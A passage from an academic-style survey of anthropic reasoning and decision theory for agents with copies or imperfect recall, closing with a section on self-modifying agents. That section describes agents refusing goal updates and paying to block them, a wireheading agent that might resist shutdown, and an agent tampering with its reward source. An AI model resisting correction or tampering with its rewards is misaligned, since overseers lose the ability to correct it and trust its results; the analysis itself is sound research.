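Schwarz prefers averaging the penalties to adding them because of a case about duplication. A traveller will wake up on one moon if a coin lands heads, and as two copies on two moons if it lands tails. Adding the penalties would make him two-thirds confident of tails on arrival. By the same reasoning, someone undecided about a physical theory on which people constantly split into copies would grow ever more confident of it without any evidence.

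Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, replies that Schwarz's rule is sensitive to details that should not matter. In Schwarz's version of the experiment, Beauty loses her memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version she loses it either way, so after heads she wakes on Wednesday with no memory of Monday. The rule includes that awakening in the average and gives 1/3. In Elga's version it gives 3/7. Averaging only over awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart would fix this, bringing the answer back to 1/2 in all three versions.

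Ackermans also has a direct argument against Lewis's view. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream every morning, before the researchers decide whether to wake her. While she is dreaming, it may be Monday or Tuesday and the coin may land either way, so she gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. Waking up rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and her credence in each of the other three rises to 1/3. Even someone who doubts that the four are exactly equal has to accept a credence in heads below 1/2, as long as the dreaming Beauty gives that combination any credence.

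A start-up check does the same for a program. Suppose the operator restores it on both days whichever way the coin lands, but stops it after one second on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. A program still running after that second should have a credence of 1/3 in heads. A halfer who accepts this must say that the right credence would have been 1/2 without the extra second. Schwarz accepts a difference of this kind, because on Sunday the agent knows that its next beliefs will occur twice if there is an extra second, but only might if there isn't. But engineers often change start-up routines, and it would be odd if that changed what a program should believe about a coin.

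Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) also argue against halfing in *Too clever by halving*. Some authors argue from the bets that Beauty should accept, as Abramowitz (2025) does in *Sleeping Kelly*.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

Thirding and halfing also apply to the program that an operator runs once if a machine is healthy and twice if it is faulty. Thirding multiplies each prior probability by the number of runs, giving 0.8 for healthy and 0.4 for faulty, then rescales them to sum to 1, so the credence in a fault rises from 0.2 to a third. Halfing leaves it at 0.2.

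Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) discusses two general principles that correspond to these rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), as *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) explains, one starts with an ordinary prior about what the world is like and then updates as if one were a random sample from the relevant observers, known as the reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before scaling, the credence in a hypothesis is:

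SSA: prior × the share of the reference class that is in one's situation

SSA with SIA: prior × the number of observers in one's situation

If only Beauty's awakenings are in the reference class, SSA gives Lewis's answers of 1/2 and then 2/3. Adding SIA gives Elga's answers. SSA's answers depend heavily on who else is in the class. Suppose a program in the Sleeping Beauty experiment shares its reference class with ten other programs. Its own runs are 1 out of 11 after heads and 2 out of 12 after tails, so its credence in heads falls from 50% to about 35%. With SIA, its credence is 1/3 with or without the other programs. A designer who chooses SSA would have to decide whether other programs, or people, belong in the reference class.

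### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter formulated an argument in 1983 that applies SSA to the human race. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives a version with two hypotheses, that 100 billion people will ever live or that 100 quadrillion will. You know that you are among the first 100 billion, which was certain on the first hypothesis but has only a one in a million chance for a random person on the second. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely before, the first is now a million times as likely as the second. Even someone who began 99.9% sure of the second should now give it a credence of about 0.1%.

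SIA cancels this exactly. The long future contains a million times as many people, so one's existence raises its odds by a factor of a million. Finding oneself early then reduces them by the same factor.

The doomsday argument works like Lewis's credence of 2/3 on a larger scale, and it has the same oddity. Suppose a bomb will soon end the human race if a fair device picks the number 47 from the numbers 1 to 50, and otherwise 100 quadrillion people will live. By the same reasoning, you should be about 99.995% confident that the device will pick 47. In a story by Bostrom, Adam and Eve will have billions of descendants if they have a child, and they firmly intend to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. On this reasoning, Adam can expect a wounded deer to limp past.

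Bostrom defended the reasoning by arguing that probabilities always mislead some people in unusual circumstances. But this doesn't address the complaint that Adam's confidence is unreasonable given what he knows, whether or not a deer turns up. Another reply blocks the argument by leaving future people out of the reference class, though *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that it is arbitrary to draw the line at people alive today.

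### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom also devised the best-known objection to SIA. He imagines that physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which the evidence supports equally. The first theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the second theory a trillion times as likely as the first. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a factor of a million, the philosopher would still consider the second a million times as likely.

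This is thirding on a large scale. If the researchers woke Beauty a trillion times after tails, a thirder would be nearly certain of tails on waking. Many people accept that conclusion for Beauty but find it absurd in cosmology. Supporters of SIA reply that the two cases have the same structure, so our intuitions about one of them must be wrong. They add that a strong opinion about how many observers exist is easier to accept than foreknowledge of a random device's outcome. This seems right, but it doesn't help much with infinite universes, since any theory with infinitely many observers like us would get all the credence if it had any to begin with.

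Either rule could be a weakness for a program. Suppose a program gives a claim a credence of one in a thousand, and someone it trusts announces a plan to start a billion copies of it only if the claim is true. If the copies would be indistinguishable from the program, SIA makes it about a million to one confident of the claim. SSA has the same effect if the copies will instead run only if the claim is false, provided that they come later than the program and know that they do. An agent that used either rule would need to be very careful about whose announcements it believed.

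### Duplicates, and doubts about the whole enterprise

Elga's first step relied on treating two indistinguishable awakenings alike, and in 2004 he defended a general version of this principle. If several people in the same possible world have exactly the same experiences, someone who knows they are one of them should give equal credence to being each one. Elga's example is Dr Evil, who receives a credible message that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, down to the experience of reading the message. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be only 50% confident that he is Dr Evil rather than the duplicate. The principle doesn't settle how to divide credence between possible worlds with different numbers of people, so both thirders and Lewis's followers can accept it.

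In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies that rationality requires even this. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is faces the ordinary kind, because in each possible world they woke at one particular time, determined by biological processes. Dr Evil and his duplicate, by contrast, both exist in the same world, and no process assigned "him" to one body or the other, so there is nothing for his credence to track.

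Adlam argues that practical results can't justify equal credences either. In her example, five copies of a person are numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and for a year each gets food in proportion to its number. Each copy then bets on its own number. To win the most bets in total, they should all say 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all say 10, as long as the copy with that number ends up more than twice as heavy as a copy with the number 1. On her view, the "right" credences only reflect how much the agent cares about each copy, which rationality doesn't determine.

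Adlam, in *Questioning Self-Location*, adds that equal credences depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who divided the results of a die roll into "one" and "not one" would give each a credence of ½. Repeated throws would soon reveal the mistake, but no experiment can show that counting each copy of a person as one possibility is the correct division. She suspects that double halfing is the right response to Sleeping Beauty, since the coin fixes Beauty's credences in the heads and tails worlds, and Beauty may divide her credence in the tails world between Monday and Tuesday as she likes.

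If Adlam is right, a program that knows it is one of 1,000 identical copies, 999 of them in tests, could be 99% sure that it is the one in real use without reasoning incorrectly. But 999 copies would then be confidently wrong, so a designer who cares about the accuracy of every copy has a good reason to build in equal credences. In Sleeping Beauty, counting the error at every awakening equally leads to a credence of 1/3 in heads, while a designer who would rather count each coin toss once should choose 1/2.

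## Choosing when several copies or moments share one decision

A rule for credences may not be enough to determine what a program with several copies will do. If one copy accepts a bet, every copy in the same position accepts it too, and decision theories disagree about whether the program should take the other copies' bets into account. Which credence rule works best depends on whether it does.

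A program can be in this position outside a coin-toss experiment. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving assistant that takes over whenever the human makes a serious mistake. The assistant has to judge how well the human drives, but privacy rules stop it from storing anything about previous mistakes. Game theorists say that such an agent has imperfect recall.

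### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the standard example. A driver in a bar is planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has passed the other.

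A rule of always exiting gets him 0, and a rule of always continuing gets him 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

A program would face the same problem if an operator restored it from the same file at each exit. Its two random choices would have to be independent. If the file also stored the state of the random number generator, both runs would draw the same number, and the program would never get home.

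Suppose the driver reaches an exit. He was certain to reach the first exit and had a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second.

A CDT driver assumes that his choice affects only the exit in front of him and that he follows the plan at the other. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, because he then has a 2/3 chance of the motel and a 1/3 chance of getting home, and 1 at the second. Its expected value is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

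Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who keeps his credence of 3/5 but treats his choice of p as applying to any later exit too. He calculates his expected payoff as:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × [p + 4(1 − p)]

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. Yet drivers who continue with probability 1/3 get only 1 on average. His reasoning has led him to abandon the best plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and still wants the same things.

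His credence is also out of date, because someone who continues only a third of the time reaches the second exit less often. His credence in being at the first exit should therefore rise to 3/4, which changes the best p again. The economist Bart Lipman described the only strategy that remains best after the credence is updated to match it, which is to continue with probability 4/9.

| How the driver reasons at an exit | Chance of continuing | Average payoff |
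|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Keeps 3/5 and resets his behaviour at both exits | 1/3 | 1 |
| Does the same, but revises 3/5 to match | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit cannot determine what he does at the other. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, recommends describing such problems so that no one faces the same decision twice on one trip, which means treating the driver as two agents. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince someone that a change of mind is a one-off when he will face identical circumstances again. They also point out that one of Gilboa's agents can always exit while the other always continues, an option the driver lacks.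 This pays 2 on average if each agent is equally likely to go first.

A designer can sometimes make that option available. If the program runs on two servers in random order and can read the server's name, it can continue on one and exit on the other.

### Credence rules and decision theories that fit together

Piccione and Rubinstein's question comes naturally to a driver who follows EDT, since he takes his present choice as evidence of what he does at the other exit. EDT also supports the best plan if he uses a different credence rule. Tewolde and colleagues compare two rules, which extend thirding and double halving to any problem with imperfect recall:

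- Generalised thirding gives each decision point a credence proportional to the expected number of times the agent reaches it.
- Generalised double halving keeps the original odds between complete courses of events that fit what the agent now observes. It then divides the credence in each one equally among the points where the agent might be.

The driver reaches at least one exit on every trip, so under double halving he learns nothing about his trip from reaching one. An EDT driver therefore still values each p at 4p − 3p² and chooses p = 2/3.

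Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal policy is stable for CDT with generalised thirding, meaning that an agent that expects to follow the policy never sees a gain from deviating. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates a 2022 theorem by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that a policy is stable for this pairing exactly when no small shift towards any act would improve it. Ex ante optimal policies are also stable for EDT with generalised double halving.

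The driver's case shows why thirding suits CDT. A small shift towards continuing changes his behaviour at both exits. Its effect on his average payoff is proportional to the gain from continuing at each exit, multiplied by the chance of reaching that exit:

1 × (2 − 0) + 2/3 × (1 − 4) = 0

Thirding credences are proportional to those same chances, so a CDT driver does the same sum on a different scale.

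The driver no longer follows the plan if we swap the credence rules. With double halving, his credence in being at the first exit is 2/3, which is 1/3 for trips that end there plus half of the other 2/3. Under CDT, continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he continues. Thirding counts a trip once for each exit it reaches, so an EDT driver with thirding maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) and continues only about 53% of the time.

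A stable policy may still be a bad one. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that the driver values his position at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 when he is at an exit. Suppose someone at each exit offers him 1.5 to give up the trip. In the bar, he would plan to accept, since 1.5 is more than 4/3. But at an exit, a CDT driver who expects to follow the old plan refuses, because 1.5 is less than 8/5. If he had expected to accept, accepting would also have been stable. CDT with thirding doesn't determine whether he should expect to accept or refuse, so a designer has to pick the policy some other way. An EDT driver with double halving accepts, because he compares whole policies for the exits. He could still get stuck on a poor policy in a problem with several kinds of decision, since he would reconsider each kind while holding his policy for the others fixed.

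### Bets at every awakening

Sleeping Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers, and in 2010 Rachael Briggs published one against thirders who follow EDT. In each, the bookmaker offers a fair bet on Sunday and a second bet at every awakening.

| Bet | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock, Sunday | +15 on tails only: −15 | +15 |
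| Hitchcock, each awakening | +10 | −10 |
| Hitchcock, total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs, Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| Briggs, each awakening | −20 | +5 |
| Briggs, total | −5 | −5 |

Whether Beauty accepts the bet on waking depends on her credence in heads and on whether she counts the same bet at her other awakening. A halfer who follows CDT values Hitchcock's bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. If she follows EDT, she counts the bet at both awakenings and expects to lose 20 after tails, so she values it at −5.

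| Beauty's view | Value of Hitchcock's bet on waking | Value of Briggs's bet on waking |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, halving | 0 | −7.5 |
| CDT, thirding | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| EDT, halving | −5 | −5 |
| EDT, thirding | −10 | 0 |

A tiny bonus is enough to make her accept a bet she values at 0. She accepts bets only under the two mismatched pairings, and under each of them she accepts a set that guarantees a loss.

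Tails leads to twice as many bets as heads, and Beauty has to count this exactly once to bet well. A thirder who follows CDT counts it in her credence, and a halfer who follows EDT counts it in the consequences. A halfer who follows CDT never counts it, while a thirder who follows EDT counts it twice. Briggs proved that the first two combinations are immune to Dutch books. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) points out that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

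Zhang, who defends halfing, blames CDT for the loss in Hitchcock's case. He argues that on Monday Beauty has not yet made Tuesday's decision, so she should not treat it as fixed. But a thirder can just as easily blame EDT for the loss in Briggs's case, so these bets cannot settle the dispute about credences.

A Dutch book of this kind is fair only if the bookmaker uses no information that the agent lacks. A bookmaker could guarantee a profit from a thirder who follows CDT by offering a bet on tails only on Mondays, but that requires using the date, which she doesn't know. Hitchcock's test is whether the bookmaker could sleep and forget alongside her and still make the offers. An alert agent would also infer from a Monday-only offer that it was Monday. Similarly, if some copies of a program may not receive an offer, a copy that receives one should treat it as evidence about which copy it is.

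Abramowitz objects that these arguments ignore how much of her wealth Beauty stakes. Suppose she repeats the experiment many times with the same pot of money, and on each awakening bets a fraction b of it on tails at even odds. A run with heads and a run with tails together multiply her money by (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is highest at b = 1/3. Her money then grows by about 9% per run. The Kelly criterion selects this fraction because it maximises long-run growth. Betting everything would maximise her expected wealth, but the first heads would bankrupt her.

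A thirder reaches the same answer on waking, because 1/3 × log(1 − b) + 2/3 × log(1 + b) is also highest at b = 1/3. Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase long-run growth is immune to Dutch books, while a halfer is not. But his halfer, like Hitchcock's victim, ignores the other awakening. If she counted both bets after tails, she would maximise ½ × log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 × log(1 + b), which again gives b = 1/3. The Kelly criterion makes the size of the bets more realistic, but it does not settle the choice between the matched pairings.

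### Copies with different information

Conitzer constructs a Dutch book against EDT that works with either credence rule. In this version, Beauty always wakes on both days. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a ticket that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In every white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour.

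| Tuesday's room | Sunday's ticket | Tickets in white or black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite colour | −20 | +9 twice | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out only one of the four equally likely results of the two coins, black followed by grey. Each of the others includes exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders should agree that "opposite" has a probability of 2/3. A CDT agent values the ticket's payout at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24. An EDT agent reasons that if she buys in a white room, she also buys in a black one, so she expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. She does the same in a black room, and she loses 2 overall.

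She mistakenly counts the purchases in black rooms only when they win. A purchase in a black room loses only when black is followed by grey, which the white room has already ruled out. As of Sunday, a policy of buying the later tickets has an expected loss of 3.

An EDT agent could avoid the loss by assuming that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer replies that this would be unreasonable if, for example, a brain scan had shown that the colour of the room does not influence her decisions. The same bets also work without memory loss, against two identical agents who wake in separate rooms and share a bank account. Copies of a program usually differ in small ways, such as their time stamps or the names of their users, so a designer should not rely on the equivalence in Briggs's proof.

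*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that such losses are a poor reason to give up a credence rule. An agent that expects Briggs's bets can commit on Sunday to accept only the first. If it can't commit, Sunday's bet is already in the past when it wakes up, and it has to judge the new bet by its current beliefs. The essay also calls it odd to let a decision theory determine credences, because someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is right would have to adjust their credence about a coin flip to match, and adjust it again if they stopped caring about their copies.

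The essay discusses an example from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose 100 copies of a program each use a calculator that is right 99% of the time to check a claim with a prior probability of 50%, and exactly one calculator gives the wrong answer. A copy whose calculator displays "true" would normally raise its credence to 99%. But EDT also counts the copies that see the same answer, 99 if the claim is true and one if it is false, so the program would bet at odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1. Each copy that saw "true" would, for instance, risk 1,000 to win 1. Before the copies check, that policy has a 50% chance of winning 99 in total and a 50% chance of losing 1,000.

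Under double halving, the program's credence stays at 50% because some copy sees "true" whether or not the claim is true. EDT then bets at the correct odds of 99 to 1. But a program that reports 50% after checking a reliable calculator is little help to anyone who wants to know what it found out. This is a reason to let the program update in the usual way and use CDT or a direct comparison of policies to decide on bets.

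### Deciding by how much the copies matter

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids credences about one's location altogether. He uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, the fact that the copies decide alike, and how much the agent values each copy's winnings. Suppose that Beauty can buy a ticket for x at each awakening, and the ticket pays 1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she can work out which purchases she would want:

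Adding up the copies' winnings: ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

Averaging them: ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

An agent that adds up the winnings should pay up to 2/3 for the ticket, and one that averages them should pay up to 1/2. The first behaves like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but they can agree about every probability. If all the winnings go to one owner's account, a program should add them up.

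"Selfish" is too vague for a specification, because two readings of it give different prices for the ticket. Suppose an operator starts either copy A or copy B at random after heads, and both after tails. If A cares only about money that A itself receives, it values the ticket at ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) and pays up to 2/3. If it cares about whichever copy exists after heads, and only about itself after tails, it pays up to 1/2.

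Averaging also reproduces the reference class problem. If the agent averages over its own copies and ten other programs, it should pay up to about 0.65 for the ticket. That matches the 35% credence in heads that the self-sampling assumption gave when ten other programs shared the reference class. Armstrong's version at least replaces the obscure question of who belongs in the class with the question of whose welfare the agent should count.

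Armstrong's theory also covers copies that are not quite identical. These agents look for a belief about how their decisions are linked that comes true if they all hold it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they both believed they would choose differently, they would both defect, so that belief would be false. Armstrong's agents adopt beliefs that make themselves true in this way with anyone who will do the same. When cooperation can benefit one agent more than another, they also need an agreed way to divide the gains, which the theory does not provide.

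### Treating a prediction as a copy

CDT normally recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the agent cannot affect the prediction. Cooper and colleagues examine what happens if the agent thinks it might be a simulation that the predictor is running.

If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, a gain of $1,000,000. If the agent is real, taking one box loses $1,000. With a credence of ½ in each, taking one box is better by ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500. This assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to get the money.

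Suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time. One way to model this is to have it toss a coin. After heads, it fills the box at random, and after tails, it simulates the agent and acts on the result. The agent makes one decision after heads and two after tails, as in Sleeping Beauty.

| Where the agent might be | Halving | Thirding | Gain from taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
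| Real, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Simulation, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected gain | $249,250 | $332,667 | |

CDT favours one box under either thirding or halving, which agrees with the ex ante comparison of $750,000 for one box and $251,000 for both. The two rules lead to different choices if the large prize is only $2,500. A policy of taking one box is then worth $1,875, and a policy of taking both is worth $1,625. With thirding, CDT takes one box, because doing so has an expected gain of about $167. With halving, the expected gain from taking one box is ¼ × 2,500 − ¾ × 1,000 = −$125, so the agent takes both.

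Other connections need more elaborate models. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who chooses twice with no memory in between and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks her twin reasons much as she does, but less decisively. The formula for this connection is the same as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea for each choice, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. In this model, Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations.

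Three policies are then stable for Dorothea under CDT: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. Cooperating about 88% of the time is the best possible policy, with an expected payoff of 2.19, and cooperating about 36% of the time is the worst, at 1.68. Changing Dorothea's credences makes the best policy available to a CDT agent but doesn't guarantee that she will find it.

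Cooper and colleagues extend the method to any case in which the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's policy, but it can fail when the prediction jumps. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's code and fills the box only if the agent has at least a 90% chance of taking one box. The best policy is to take one box exactly 90% of the time. A CDT agent will randomize this way only if both acts seem equally good to it. Credences that make them equal when the prize is $1,000,000 will not make them equal when it is $2,000,000, although the best policy is the same. They prove that in some problems with jumps, no credence rule works if it ignores payoffs, takes seriously any exact copy that might exist and gives no credence to situations that cannot occur.

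A more basic objection is that many predictors don't simulate the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with anything certain to act as it does, but a causal theorist has little reason to accept this when the predictor relies on facts like the agent's schooling and blood pressure. Cooper and colleagues' results are most useful when someone could be running the agent's code, and an agent that is a program often has good reason to suspect this.

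### Finding a good policy

A designer could try to avoid these disputes by calculating the ex ante optimal policy and building it in. If the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, a computer can find that policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard for forgetful agents, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee arbitrarily close approximations either. This holds even when the tree is three moves deep and every decision point looks the same to the agent.

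The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², is easy to maximise, but finding the best strategy for other forgetful agents can be hard. This is because any polynomial, with any number of variables, is the expected payoff of some forgetful agent, and maximising polynomials is hard in general.

Policies that are stable for CDT with thirding are easier to find, because they include the points where step-by-step improvement stops. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that a computer can find one in polynomial time if moderate precision is enough. The same is true of EDT with double halving when the number of acts at each decision is limited. In both cases, polynomial time is probably not enough for very high precision. Improvement can also stop at a policy that isn't the best one. For example, it stops for the driver who refuses 1.5 at every exit, because any small increase in his chance of accepting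 would lower his average payoff.

When an agent that forgets its earlier choices faces an opponent, the game may have no Nash equilibrium. In a penalty shoot-out from the same paper, a kicker picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper can exploit it. If she and the goalkeeper both choose evenly at random, she would do better by always picking left, because her two choices would then match. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that a weaker kind of equilibrium always exists. It is based on Piccione and Rubinstein's approach of treating each moment of decision as a separate self.

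The kicker's problem disappears if she tosses a coin beforehand and can read the result at both moments. A program can do the same if both runs use the same random seed, but the absent-minded driver has to avoid a shared seed.

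## Choosing which utility function judges a self-modification

The goals of the driver, Beauty and the kicker never change. A program that can rewrite its own code might change its own goal, so its designer also has to decide how the program should judge such changes.

Suppose the agent that looks after machines can install an update that makes it count repairs as free. It now repairs a machine only after an alarm, at an expected cost of 0.98. The updated agent, its successor, would repair every machine, which costs 3 by the agent's current figures. The agent therefore has a reason to refuse the update, and it should be willing to accept an extra cost of up to 2.02 per machine to stop anyone else from installing it.

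An agent's final goals are the things it pursues for their own sake. The agent is more likely to act for its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, which gives it a reason now to prevent changes to them. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stephen Omohundro made this argument in a general form in 2007 and 2008, and Bostrom calls the behaviour it predicts goal-content integrity. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which a sensible agent changes whenever it learns of a better way to reach its final goals.

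Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program can move to new hardware or leave exact duplicates behind. He avoids Omohundro's term "drive" because the agent need not feel any urge, just as most people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so. He also allows that an agent may sometimes change its goals, for example to make its promises credible.

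The argument assumes that the agent judges the update by its current utility function and foresees how its successor will behave, but neither assumption holds for every agent.

### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* models an agent that, at each step t, picks both an ordinary act, such as a chess move, and uₜ₊₁, the utility function it will have at the next step. To leave itself unchanged, it picks its current utility function. An observation follows, and then the successor makes the next pair of choices. Each utility function gives every step a score from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step count for less than the one before.

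In another version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly. This makes little difference to what the agent can become, because any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the latest act follows the policy and 0 when it doesn't. Ordinary learning is not self-modification in this model, because a policy already specifies what the agent does after every history, including histories in which it learns something.

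Let hₜ stand for all the ordinary acts and observations up to step t, and E for the expected value. The paper compares three ways for the agent to value its options at step 1:

Hedonistic: E[u₂(h₁) + γ × u₃(h₂) + γ² × u₄(h₃) + …], as if the present policy chose every later act

Ignorant: E[u₁(h₁) + γ × u₁(h₂) + γ² × u₁(h₃) + …], as if the present policy chose every later act

Realistic: E[u₁(h₁) + γ × u₁(h₂) + γ² × u₁(h₃) + …], with each successor choosing its own acts

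A hedonistic agent evaluates the future using the utility functions it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but overlooks how a modification would affect its later actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes this effect into account.

### The chess agent

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility function returns the reward that the chess program reports. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

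Some versions of Super Mario have such a bug, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*).

Suppose each step is one game, worth 1 if the agent wins and 0 otherwise. The agent wins 90% of its games. After the change, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another and would win only 50%. The discount factor is 0.9, so a score of 1 in every game is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the change takes effect before the next game, the three agents value their options as follows.

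| Agent | Keep the utility function | Change it to a constant 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | Either |
| Realistic | 9 | 5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 because its new utility function gives every game the maximum score, won or lost. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep winning 90% of the time and that its utility will still depend on winning, so the change seems to make no difference. The realistic agent works out that its successor will win half its games, and scores those games with its current utility function.

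Once the hedonistic agent has made the change, its only remaining task is to stop anyone from reversing it. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, which could make it hard to shut down. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper leaves open which would happen.

### What the theorems establish

The paper proves a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, changing its utility function to a constant 1 is optimal after every history, because no step can score more than 1 and scoring 1 at every step gives the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The same is true of a hedonistic agent that foresees how its successor will act.

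An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans with the same ordinary acts, even if they involve different modifications. The agent may therefore modify itself at any time, and the likely harm is accidental. For example, it could damage its own circuits because it doesn't expect the damage to affect what it does next.

The theorem for realistic agents supports Omohundro's argument. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, u₁, then at every later step its current policy also chooses an action that is optimal by u₁, however the agent has modified itself.

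The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy still chooses optimally by u₁, and the agent is considering a successor that would choose badly after one observation. The original policy would do at least as well after every observation, and better after that one. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the successor must have a lower expected value than the original policy, and an agent that chooses optimally won't pick it. For example, if the successor would be worth 5 instead of 9 after an observation with a probability of 1%, picking it would lower the expected value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.036. Any successor the agent picks must therefore choose optimally at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that.

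A realistic agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as making its code run faster without changing what it does. Penalising all self-modification would block useful changes too.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that a self-modifying agent will never change its policy, but he assumed that it changes only for a strict improvement. He thought this reasonable because a change that gains nothing isn't worth the effort. But his result depends heavily on this assumption, which would also stop the ignorant chess agent from typing the command, because that agent values both options at 9. It would type the command for an extra reward of 0.01. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, while the later theorem shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however the agent breaks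 ties.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The theorem covers only the histories that the agent reaches. The realistic agent would not rate a successor lower for playing terribly after an opening move that the original agent would never make. If an operator overrode the agent and made that move, the successor could lose a game that the original would have won.

The theorem also requires the agent to know what each modification does, so it does not apply to an agent that has to find out by trying. The paper gives the example of a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. This is a self-modification because it changes how the rover will act from then on, but a rover that has never hit a rock may not foresee the damage.

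More seriously, the theorem doesn't rule out that the agent will tamper with its inputs. The chess agent's utility function returns whatever reward the chess program reports. If the agent can alter that program to report a win every time, its present utility function assigns the result a utility of 10. A realistic agent will therefore alter the program, even though it refuses to alter itself.

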